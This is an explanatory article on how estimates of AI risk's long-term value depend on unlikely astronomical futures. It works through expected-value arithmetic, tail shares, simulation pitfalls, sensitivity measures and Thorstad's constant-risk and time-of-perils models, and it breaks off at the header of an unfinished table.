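# How far long-range AI forecasts depend on assumptions about unlikely, distant outcomes

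## What long-range AI forecasts estimate and how rare outcomes can decide the answer

Long-range AI forecasts estimate how artificial intelligence will affect humanity over decades, centuries or longer. Researchers and funders use them to decide how much to spend on making AI safe, and how to weigh that against spending on problems such as malaria. Some forecasts concern a single event within a lifetime. Others try to value everything that might follow, including futures that last billions of years. Such a future can account for nearly all of the estimated value even if the estimator thinks it very unlikely.

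### Event, date and value forecasts

An event forecast estimates the probability that something happens by a certain date, for example that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A date forecast estimates when something will happen, such as the year when AI first matches human experts at every kind of intellectual work. A value forecast estimates the expected value of a policy or technology, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

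Event forecasts and date forecasts are closely related. If a forecaster gives the probability that AI will have matched human experts by each year, the median date is the year in which that probability reaches 50%. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that AI never matches them can still give a median date, but not an average one, because "never" is not a number that can be averaged.

Unlike event forecasts, value forecasts can depend on what would happen after the forecast period. Suppose that a forecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, and that ten billion people would live in each later century if humanity survived. If humanity would have died out in 2200 anyway, extinction in 2100 prevents ten billion lives. If it would have lasted another billion years, or ten million centuries, extinction prevents 10¹⁷ lives (a 1 followed by 17 zeros). The probability of extinction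 by 2100 is 1% in both cases, but the expected loss is 100 million lives in the first and 10¹⁵ in the second, ten million times as many.

The rule behind this is short:

expected loss = probability of the event × average loss if the event happens

A home insurer calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance of a fire by the average damage. If one house in 1,000 burns each year and the average fire costs $80,000, the expected loss is $80 per house. The insurer can take both numbers from records. There are no records of how much future human extinction would remove, so that number is an average over imagined futures, some short and some enormous. Two people who agree on a 1% chance of extinction can therefore disagree about the expected loss by a factor of millions.

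An event forecast also depends on how the event is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's future. Extinction is settled on the day it happens, but disempowerment is permanent only if people never regain control, which might take centuries to find out. "Existential catastrophe", the usual term for extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, covers both. An event forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 therefore includes a small claim about the time after 2100, although it still doesn't depend on how many people live then. The paper gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and forecasters who do should state which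 outcome each probability is for.

### Averages, tails and changing rates

A raffle with 500 tickets and one $1,000 prize gives each ticket an expected value of $2, though no ticket pays $2. Expected value is a mean, or average, and a mean can be far from the median, the middle value. On a street with nine houses worth $300,000 each and one worth $30 million, the median price is $300,000 and the mean is $3.27 million. No house on the street is worth close to the mean, but multiplying the mean by the number of houses gives the value of the whole street.

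The tail is the unlikely, extreme end of a probability distribution. For someone whose train to work usually takes half an hour, the tail is the two or three mornings a year when the line closes and the trip takes three hours. Those mornings barely change the yearly average. When a distribution has a fat tail, extreme outcomes can dominate the average, because their probability falls only as a power of their size. Book sales roughly follow this pattern. Suppose one title in 100 sells more than 10,000 copies, one in 1,000 more than 100,000, and one in 10,000 more than a million. Titles that sell ten times as many copies are only ten times rarer, so each tenfold band of sales adds about as much to the publisher's average sales per title as the band below it.

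A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something fails, given that it has not failed yet. For a ten-year-old fridge that still works, it could be the chance of a breakdown this year. A process is non-stationary when its rates or rules change over time, so past data may not describe its future. For example, once builders have paved the fields upstream of a town, its old flood records are a poor guide to next winter's floods.

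### Where the astronomical values come from

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes the value of the future as a sum over periods of time, which could be centuries:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

P(t) is the probability that humanity reaches period t, and it depends on the hazard rate in every period up to then. N(t) is the expected number of beings who matter morally in that period, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives. The total can become very large if the sum covers a very long time, if N(t) grows, or both.

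The best-known figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He calculated that if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. For a technologically mature civilisation that runs emulations of human brains on computers, he got 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

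Bostrom gave this last figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which still leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then considered reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, which gives 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. The printed paper instead gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. This error explains why a reader who posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* on a forum could not make sense of it. The error does not change the recommendation, because 10²⁰ lives is still many times the number of people alive today.

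In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nicholas Beckstead assigns at least a 1% chance to humanity lasting a billion years. If it does, he assigns at least a 1% chance to its spreading among the stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Multiplying these gives 1% × 1% × 100 trillion = 10 billion expected years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. That figure is an average, and it comes from a one-in-ten-billion chance of gaining 100 trillion years.

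Beckstead can treat that chance as equal in value to a certain 10,000 years only if an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, an assumption he calls risk neutrality. He also assumes that the value of history is roughly the sum of the values of its periods, that a period with good lives in it is better than an empty one, and that it makes no difference when a period occurs. He calls some of these assumptions very debatable. He defends the assumption about timing only briefly because few philosophers dispute it, though many economists do.

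Multiplying a reduction in risk by the value of the future can overstate the benefit if the reduction applies only to this century. Sittler, following the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a "trivial model", V = (1 − R) × A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk, over all time, that it fails to. Lowering R by one in a million adds a millionth of A. But R is easy to confuse with the risk in this century alone. Suppose humanity has only one chance in 1,000 of surviving all the later centuries. Removing a one-in-a-million risk now then adds a billionth of A, a thousand times less than the simple multiplication gives.

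### From future lives to lives saved per $100

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill applied the argument to spending on AI in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their work is central to longtermism, which is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is among the main moral priorities of the present (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). The paper starts from six possible futures, using figures from Toby Newberry, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the table below, "digital life" means conscious beings that run on computers, and the last column multiplies each total by a credence of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

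| Future | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives | Expected lives at 0.01% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Earth only, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10²³ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10³² |
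| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴¹ |

A 1 in 10,000 chance of the largest future adds 10⁴¹ expected lives, whereas certainty of the smallest would add 10¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the largest scenario to which someone gives any credence tends to drive the whole estimate, and how they divide the rest of their credence hardly matters. Pessimistic scenarios change the estimate much less. A 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects ten billion lives per century for a million years moves just 1% of their credence to a trillion per century for 100 million years, their expected number rises about a hundredfold.

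*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates about 10³⁰ expected future lives, or about 10²⁸ under extreme pessimism about the more expansive futures. For comparison, Newberry cites an estimate that around 100 billion people (10¹¹) have ever lived. Newberry's estimate of future lives is robust in the sense that it remains very large under pessimistic assumptions, but almost all of it comes from the expansive futures. Making those futures a hundred times less likely therefore divides the total by about a hundred, which still leaves 10²⁸.

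Greaves and MacAskill adopt 10²⁴ as their main estimate and think any reasonable figure must be at least that high. They sympathise with the worry that this makes the case rest on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The 10¹⁴ figure leaves out both space settlement and digital life. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same figure another way, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives in each century.

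For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance over the coming century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions mean that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Each $100 is a ten-millionth of that spending, so it would cut the risk by 10⁻¹². Multiplying by 10²⁴ future lives gives an expected trillion lives saved per $100. They compare this with distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000.

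| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The AI row has the largest numbers and the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there are no hard quantitative data for it. The 0.1% and 1% figures are judgements informed partly by expert surveys, whereas the asteroid figures start from counts of objects in the sky.

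On those judgements, though, AI safety beats bednets even without an astronomical future. At a risk reduction of 10⁻¹² per $100, it saves more lives than bednets once the future holds more than 25 billion lives, which is two and a half centuries at ten billion per century. The astronomical part of the estimate increases AI safety's advantage but doesn't change which option is better. With less generous inputs, it can. Greaves and MacAskill try an AI risk of 0.001%, of which $1 billion removes only 0.001%, and with 10¹⁴ future lives this saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They consider that combination unreasonable but grant that the matter is contentious. With those two percentages, AI safety would match bednets only if the future lasted about 25 million years at ten billion lives per century.

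### Vast benefit and vast harm

The large futures in this arithmetic can be bad ones. In Sittler's sum, Q(t) can be negative, for instance under a stable and repressive world government, and each additional century or planet then makes the total worse. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, list ways AI could change the far future, including making extinction more or less likely, locking in a totalitarian regime for an extremely long time, and bringing lasting improvements such as the end of all disease. They find it far from clear whether the overall effect will be positive or negative.

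The sign of an expected-value estimate, and with it the advice to speed a technology up or hold it back, can depend on a difference of one in a million between two guessed probabilities. Suppose a vast good future has two chances in a million and an equally vast bad one has one chance in a million. Each contains 10²⁴ lives, with a good life counted as +1 and a bad life as −1. The expected value is +10¹⁸, and swapping the two probabilities makes it −10¹⁸. If the remaining 99.9997% of the distribution holds only futures of ordinary size, no plausible change to it could reverse either result.

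Greaves and MacAskill partly answer this difficulty. They accept that if the future were bad on average, reducing the risk of extinction would no longer be good in expectation. But they argue that work on AI would still be valuable, because in many AI scenarios a huge civilisation exists with or without that work, and the work makes it better. This argument does not support efforts whose only effect is to make a large future more likely.

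Anyone assessing a long-range AI estimate has to find out how much of it comes from the largest futures, and whether the assumptions about later risks, lasting effects and small probabilities are reliable enough to support that part of the estimate. They also have to ask whether the trends behind those assumptions will continue, and whether the decision would change if they did not.

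## Measuring how much of an estimate comes from the tail

The tail share of an estimate is the fraction of its expected value that comes from outcomes beyond a stated cut-off. The cut-off can be a date, such as the year 3000, or a quantile, such as the largest 1% of outcomes. These two kinds of cut-off can give very different tail shares for the same model. An analyst should compute the tail share first, because a small one makes several of the later tests unnecessary.

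### Tail share by date and by quantile

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* considers a world with a 20% risk of extinction over the first 100 years and a 0.01% risk in each year after that. The world ends after 10,000 years in any case, and each year that humanity survives counts as 1. The expected value is 5,117 years, of which about 5,027, or 98%, come after year 100.

Yet this estimate doesn't depend on unlikely outcomes, since this model gives humanity an 80% chance of reaching year 100 and a 30% chance of lasting all 10,000 years. A cut-off by date only measures how far away the value is. To measure how much of the value comes from unlikely outcomes, an analyst ranks the possible outcomes by size and adds up what the largest 1% contribute.

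The share of an estimate that comes from the tail is easy to calculate if the quantity follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when many uncertain factors are multiplied together, as they are in long-range estimates. σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, measures the spread. About two-thirds of outcomes lie within a factor of exp(σ) of the median, which is a factor of 2.7 at σ = 1, 20 at σ = 3 and 148 at σ = 5. A 90% range for the size of the future that covers seven powers of ten implies a σ of about 4.9.

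Two formulas, which follow from results in Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, give the rest:

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

share of the mean from outcomes above z = Φ(σ − z)

Here z is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. Weighting each outcome by its size shifts the curve σ standard deviations to the right, so the tail share is the area under the shifted curve beyond z. For the top 1% of outcomes, z is 2.33.

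| σ | Mean ÷ median | Share of the mean from the top 1% | Outcomes that supply half the mean | Random draws needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 9% | top 1 in 6 | 170 |
| 3 | 90 | 75% | top 1 in 740 | 810,000 |
| 5 | 268,000 | 99.6% | top 1 in 3.5 million | 7 trillion |

Strictly speaking, the lognormal is not fat-tailed. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) explains that its tail eventually shrinks faster than any power of size, and that its mean and variance are always finite. But at σ = 5 the mean still depends heavily on the tail, since 99.4% of outcomes fall below the mean.

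Tail shares need more care when some outcomes are negative. In the earlier example with two vast futures, the good one contributes +2 × 10¹⁸ to an expected value of 10¹⁸, or 200% of the total. This figure is correct but confusing, so it is clearer to report the good and bad tails separately. In either form, a tail share describes an assumed distribution, so it will be wrong if the assumed probability of a vast future is a thousand times too high.

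### Recomputing without the tail

Truncation means recomputing the estimate without anything beyond a chosen cut-off. In Muñoz Morán's example, an action that halves the risk of extinction for five years is worth 28.6 years of life for the whole world. The same action is worth 4.3 years if the analyst ignores everything after year 1,000, and half a year if the analyst ignores everything after year 100. It's best to try several cut-offs. If the estimate levels off as the cut-off moves outwards, the far tail matters little, but if it keeps growing, the result depends largely on which cut-off the analyst chose.

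The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, counts nothing after 1,000 years by default, though users can extend this. An estimate truncated in this way shows what the action would be worth if later years didn't count, but gives no reason to think that they don't. The result can also depend on whether the analyst drops extreme outcomes or caps their size. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, dropping the top 1% leaves 91% of the mean, while capping those outcomes at the 99th percentile leaves 97%. At σ = 5, both methods leave less than 1%.

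Many estimates combine a handful of scenarios, which the analyst can remove one at a time. Muñoz Morán values reducing extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its existing level for five years, under 20 combinations of a path for that risk and a path for the growth of value. He doesn't assign probabilities to the combinations. If all 20 are equally likely, the reduction is worth an average of about 5,750 years of value at today's level, but less than one year in the median scenario.

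Removing the largest scenario, in which risk falls after a dangerous period and value grows with the cube of time, reduces the average to about 3,180. The effect looks moderate because a similar scenario, with two dangerous periods and the same cubic growth, remains. Together, the two scenarios supply 86% of the original average, and removing both reduces it to about 910. Removing scenarios one at a time can hide dependence on an assumption that several of them share, so it helps to remove them in groups as well.

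The analyst also has to decide how to reassign the removed scenario's probability. The figures above are based on dividing it equally among the remaining scenarios. Assigning it to a scenario in which the action achieves nothing would lower the result further. This choice matters most when the removed scenario had a high probability.

### Break-even values and elasticities

A large tail share doesn't always matter to a decision. A break-even value shows how far an input must move before the preferred option changes. In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of AI safety with bednets, the break-even number of future lives is 25 billion. With 10¹⁴ future lives, their most cautious figure, $100 spent on AI safety matches bednets if it reduces the risk by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. They estimate a reduction of 10⁻¹², which is 4,000 times as large.

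Whether a 4,000-fold margin is enough depends on how wrong the estimate could be. Greaves and MacAskill tried pessimistic inputs 100,000 times lower than their main ones, though they thought these unreasonable. A break-even value doesn't show how likely an input is to be on the wrong side of it, and it is calculated with every other input fixed. If risk reduction and future lives are both uncertain, every pair of values whose product is 0.025 is a break-even point.

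Elasticity is the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in an input. Muñoz Morán gives formulas for the value of the future when extinction risk stays constant at r per period. For small r, the value is roughly proportional to 1/r if each period is worth the same, and to 1/r², 1/r³ or 1/r⁴ if value grows linearly, quadratically or cubically. The elasticities with respect to r are therefore about −1, −2, −3 and −4. Halving the risk doubles the value of the future in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the last.

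The elasticity of a lognormal's mean with respect to σ is σ². At σ = 5, a 1% error in σ changes the mean by roughly 25% but doesn't change the median. In an estimate built from scenarios, the elasticity with respect to one scenario's probability equals that scenario's share of the total, if the other probabilities stay fixed. The two cubic scenarios above have a combined elasticity of 0.86.

Elasticities are reliable only for small changes. Raising σ from 5 to 6 is a 20% increase, so an elasticity of 25 implies that the mean becomes 6 times as large, but it actually becomes 245 times as large. Elasticities also don't reflect how uncertain each input is. In a simple product such as probability × future lives, both inputs have an elasticity of exactly 1, even if the analyst knows one to within a factor of two and the other only to within a factor of a trillion.

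### Why simulation can miss the tail

Most complicated estimates come from Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, repeats this many times and averages the results. The method works badly when the mean depends mostly on rare draws.

A lognormal with σ = 5 and a median of 1 has a true mean of about 268,000. Half of that mean comes from the largest 1 in 3.5 million draws, so a run of 100,000 draws has a 97% chance of containing none of them. A typical run gives an estimate of about a third of the true mean. The standard error calculated from that run is only about a tenth of the true mean, so the estimate is about six standard errors too low. Doubling the length of the run raises the typical estimate only to about two-fifths of the true mean, so an analyst watching the average would conclude that it had settled.

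*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a general result about this problem. Suppose an analyst stops as soon as the variance estimated from the draws falls below some tolerance. The analyst will very probably stop within a number of draws that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the quantity is to estimate. Since some quantities need arbitrarily many draws, the rule can't be a sound test. The paper's upper limit on the number of draws before stopping is more than 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but the paper also gives an ordinary example in which the estimated error stays misleadingly small.

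Rethink Priorities had this problem with its model, which makes 150,000 draws for each input. When users allow a long future, the average value of reducing existential risk swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. The sign can change because the model includes a chance that a project backfires and causes an extinction that would not have happened otherwise. The average settles only after billions of draws.

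The easiest remedy is to calculate exactly whatever parts of the estimate allow it. The mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means, so finding it requires no random draws. An analyst who gives a one-in-a-billion credence to a galactic civilisation can value that scenario separately and multiply by the credence, instead of relying on random draws to include it. Even when the full model is too complicated for this, testing the simulation on a simplified version with a known answer can show whether it is badly off.

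Importance sampling draws more often from the region that contributes most to the mean, then gives those draws less weight to compensate. In the lognormal example, the analyst can centre the bell curve on z = 5 instead of 0. Each draw then has the value exp(5z) and the weight exp(12.5 − 5z). Their product is always exp(12.5), the true mean, so a single draw is enough. This works perfectly only because the analyst already knew from the formula where the mean comes from.

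Importance sampling can do worse than plain simulation if its draws are badly placed. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) examines how many draws each method needs to estimate the probability of a rare event. Plain simulation needs many more draws than one divided by that probability. Importance sampling can need far fewer, but not if its draws land on the event much less often than plain draws would. The paper's calculations also suggest that plain simulation may converge faster when both methods have enough draws to work.

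Another check is to repeat the run with different random draws. In 100 runs of 100,000 draws at σ = 5, an analyst should expect about three draws in total from the region that supplies half the mean. Any one of them raises its run's average to at least 2.7 times the true mean. Most runs will give similar averages that are much too low, and a few will give far higher ones that it would be a mistake to discard as outliers.

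Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest single draw's share of the total over repeated runs, and accepting the result only if that average is small, say below 1%. In the σ = 5 runs it is around a third, so the estimate correctly fails the check. But they also give a case in which a bad estimate passes. If one possibility among N carries about half the total and the others are all equal, a run much shorter than N will probably contain only the equal ones, and the largest draw's share will look small. A model with one vast and very improbable future has this form.

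### Sobol indices and why they fail here

Once analysts know that the tail matters, they usually want to know which inputs are responsible. A common tool is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. It is the share of the variance of a result Y that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of an input X:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and E[Y | X] is the mean of Y once X is known. The index runs from 0 to 1.

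The formula for a Sobol index requires a finite variance, which many fat-tailed distributions don't have. Conte and Kelly, for example, report an estimate in which US hurricane damage has infinite variance. Any finite set of draws still has a finite variance, so software will print an index for such a model even though there is no true value to estimate. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis* that ordinary error bars for the index also require a finite average fourth power, and that Sobol indices are less suitable for studying the median or the tail.

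Even a finite variance may not be enough for reliable Sobol' indices, because a few draws can determine it. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) tested how much very lopsided outputs distort the estimated indices. Once the sample reached 100,000 draws, the distortion was mild even in the worst case, which had a skewness (a standard measure of lopsidedness) of 63. A lognormal with σ = 5 is far outside the tested range, with a skewness of about 2 × 10¹⁶.

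Even exact indices can mislead. Suppose an estimate is the product of two independent lognormal inputs, one with σ = 3 and the other with σ = 4, so the product is lognormal with σ = 5. The first input's index is 0.00001% and the second's is 0.012%, so both seem irrelevant, although they are the model's only sources of uncertainty. Almost all the variance comes from cases where both inputs are extreme at once, which an index for one input alone leaves out. For the logarithm of the product, the indices are a sensible 36% and 64%, but they then explain the result's order of magnitude instead of its mean, and the logarithm doesn't exist for negative results.

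Other measures compare the whole distribution of results before and after an input becomes known. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) found that Sobol indices ranked wind speed far above humidity, because fixing the wind removed the heavy tail, whereas two of three whole-distribution measures put humidity first. The paper treats the Sobol ranking as misleading. It is less clear that the same judgment applies to a long-range AI estimate, because a measure that a heavy tail barely affects may also miss an input that affects only the top 0.01% of outcomes, where nearly all the expected value may lie. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) gives a way to rank inputs by their effect on a chosen extreme quantile, which suits such estimates better.

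All of these rankings depend on the distributions assumed for the inputs. Hart and Gremaud (2018) argue in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* that the usefulness of Sobol indices therefore depends on whether they remain stable under reasonable changes to those distributions.

### Value of information

An input can dominate an estimate without affecting what anyone should do. The value of information measures how much an input matters to the decision. For a single input, this is called the expected value of partial perfect information, and it equals the expected value of choosing after learning the input's true value minus the expected value of choosing now.

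Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, illustrate it with three systems that protect against a hazard.

| € million | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Expected damage | 5.31 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Total | 18.31 | 15.84 | 17.12 |

System 2 is the best choice on current knowledge. The strength of system 1 is uncertain and strongly affects its expected damage. But learning that strength is valuable only if it might prove high enough to bring the expected damage below €2.84 million, which would make system 1 cheaper overall. Straub and colleagues also separate uncertainty that research could reduce from pure chance, such as the height of a future flood. There is often no point in estimating the value of information that nobody can obtain.

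The same calculation works for the choice between AI safety and bednets. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that $100 spent on AI safety cuts extinction risk by 10⁻¹² and a 90% chance that it does nothing, and expects 10¹⁴ future lives. AI safety then saves 10 lives per $100 in expectation, against 0.025 for bednets. The AI safety estimate depends entirely on whether the work has any effect. But finding out would add only 0.0225 expected lives saved per $100, because there is a 90% chance that the funder would switch to bednets and save 0.025 lives instead of none. With 2.5 × 10¹¹ future lives, the two options tie at 0.025 expected lives, and the same information would nearly double the expected number of lives saved.

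*Value of Information* (2017) explains that these figures are upper limits, because a real study rarely reveals an input exactly. The value of a particular study is the improvement expected from the data it would collect. The value of information is also an expected value, so it has the same weaknesses as the original estimate. Rare draws can dominate it, simulation can miss those draws, and it relies on the same assumed probabilities.

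### Whether the tail itself is right

None of these tests can show that the assumed tail is correct, and ordinary data often can't either. For example, the top 1% of a lognormal with σ = 1 supplies 9% of the mean. Replacing that top 1% with a power-law tail, in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^-1.1, raises the share to 43% and leaves the other 99% of the distribution unchanged. With an exponent of 1.01 instead of 1.1, the share is 87%, and with an exponent of 1 or less the mean is infinite. A hundred observations would contain about one from the region where these distributions differ.

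More data improves estimates of heavy-tailed quantities only slowly. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) simulated estimating a rare event's probability from limited data about its causes. When the causes were heavy-tailed, the estimates tended to be too low, and their error ranges often excluded the true probability. A million observations of heavy-tailed causes worked about as well as a thousand of light-tailed ones. According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), the average of a fat-tailed "80/20" distribution, in which a fifth of cases account for four-fifths of the total, takes 10¹⁴ observations to estimate as reliably as the average of a bell curve can be estimated from 30.

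Tail shares measured directly from data are also biased. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) recommends calculating the tail share from a fitted distribution instead. This removes the bias only if the chosen family of distributions is right about outcomes larger than any in the data. There are no observations of the size of humanity's future, so the analyst has to choose the shape of the tail by judgement. The analyst can then treat that shape as another uncertain input and recompute the estimate under several shapes that fit the less extreme possibilities equally well.

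The links between inputs need the same treatment. Rethink Priorities draws each input independently, so its model assumes that the chance of a project backfiring is unrelated to how fast humanity would settle space. The organisation warns that if backfiring were more likely in the worlds with the fastest expansion, the expected value of reducing existential risk might be massively negative.

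## Testing the assumed path of extinction risk over time

An estimate of how many people will ever live depends on an assumption about the extinction risk in every future century, though few analysts state it. Two analysts who agree about the risk in this century can still differ by a factor of 2,000 on the value of reducing it if they disagree about whether the danger will eventually pass.

### Constant risk

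The simplest assumption is that the risk never changes. Toby Ord built a model on it, and Sittler (whom later papers cite as Adamczewski) developed it. The philosopher David Thorstad took it further in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and *High risk, low reward* (2023). Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The hazard rate is r per century, and extinction is the only kind of catastrophe. Humanity gets the value of the i-th century only if it survives i centuries in a row, which has probability (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the future is therefore

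V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

For the last step, call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by (1 − r) gives the same sum without its first term, so (1 − r)S = S − (1 − r), which rearranges to S = (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v. Very distant centuries add almost nothing unless r is tiny. At 1%, the expected future is 99 centuries long, and the first 69 centuries account for half of that.

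Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If it survives, it has had this century, worth v, and it faces a future exactly like the one it faced at the start, worth v(1 − r)/r. Those add up to v/r, so

value of the cut = f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth removes 2 percentage points and protects five centuries' worth of value, so the cut is worth 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 2%, the same cut removes 0.2 percentage points and protects fifty centuries' worth, which is also worth 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

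Reducing extinction risk this century is worth far less if the risk stays high in later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a trillion lives saved per $100 comes from multiplying a risk reduction of 10⁻¹² by 10²⁴ future lives. If the total risk is 20% in every century and each century holds ten billion lives, surviving this century yields an expected 50 billion lives, and the same $100 saves 0.05 lives. That is still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save, but bednets would save more if the constant risk were above 40%.

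### When pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk

People who think extinction is likely this century usually take that as a reason to spend more on preventing it. Thorstad concludes that, in this model, a higher risk is no reason to spend more if projects cut risk by a fraction, and is a reason against it if they cut risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 2%. Ord found no level of risk between the extremes at which reducing it is especially valuable. There is little future to protect when the risk is high, and little risk to remove when it is low.

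Thorstad's conclusion depends on r doing two jobs. Sittler separates this century's risk, r₁, from the risk in each later century, r. The value of a fractional cut is then

f × r₁ × v/r

The cut is worth more if extinction risk is high this century, but less if it stays high in later centuries. These effects cancel only for a forecaster who is equally pessimistic about both periods. The analyst therefore needs the forecaster's estimate of the risk after 2100 as well as the chance of extinction by 2100, because the two matter equally in the formula.

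Two other changes to the model help less than one might expect. One lets later centuries be worth more than this one, because they hold more people or better lives. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first in the linear case, 100 times as much in the quadratic case, and 1,000 times as much in the cubic case. The table gives Thorstad's results for a one-tenth cut in this century's risk, in multiples of v, and adds the constant case.

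| Growth of value | Risk 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth produces enormous values only when risk is low. At 20% risk, even cubic growth, which would need something like constant expansion through space, gives about 60 centuries' worth of value. High risk reduces value more when growth is faster, because it makes the later, most valuable centuries less likely to be reached.

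The other change lets the project reduce risk in every century, not just this one. The project's value then becomes f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by one tenth would be worth 0.56v, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths would be worth 45v. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value in this model, but Thorstad knows of no proposed project that could do that.

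### A fall in risk after this century

Someone who believes both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must assume that the risk is high now (a large r₁) but will be low later (a small r). This is the time of perils hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later century, surviving this century is worth 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which is worth 200v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% in every century.

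An analyst who gives only a 1% credence to the fall, and 99% to constant risk, gets

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v ≈ 2.1v

About 95% of this estimate comes from the 1% credence that extinction risk falls. Doubling that credence to 2% almost doubles the estimate, while halving the value under constant risk reduces it by about 2%. The two scenarios contribute equally when the credence is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Above that level, the estimate depends mostly on how likely the fall in risk is.

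The date when the risk falls also matters. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, humanity has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries before it benefits from the safe ones. In Thorstad's formula, the main part of a cut's value is f × r₁ × (1 − r₁)^(N−1) × V(safe), where V(safe) is the value of the future once the danger is over. The table uses his formula with a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period (r₁ = 0.2) and a one-tenth cut in this century's risk (f = 0.1).

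| Later risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
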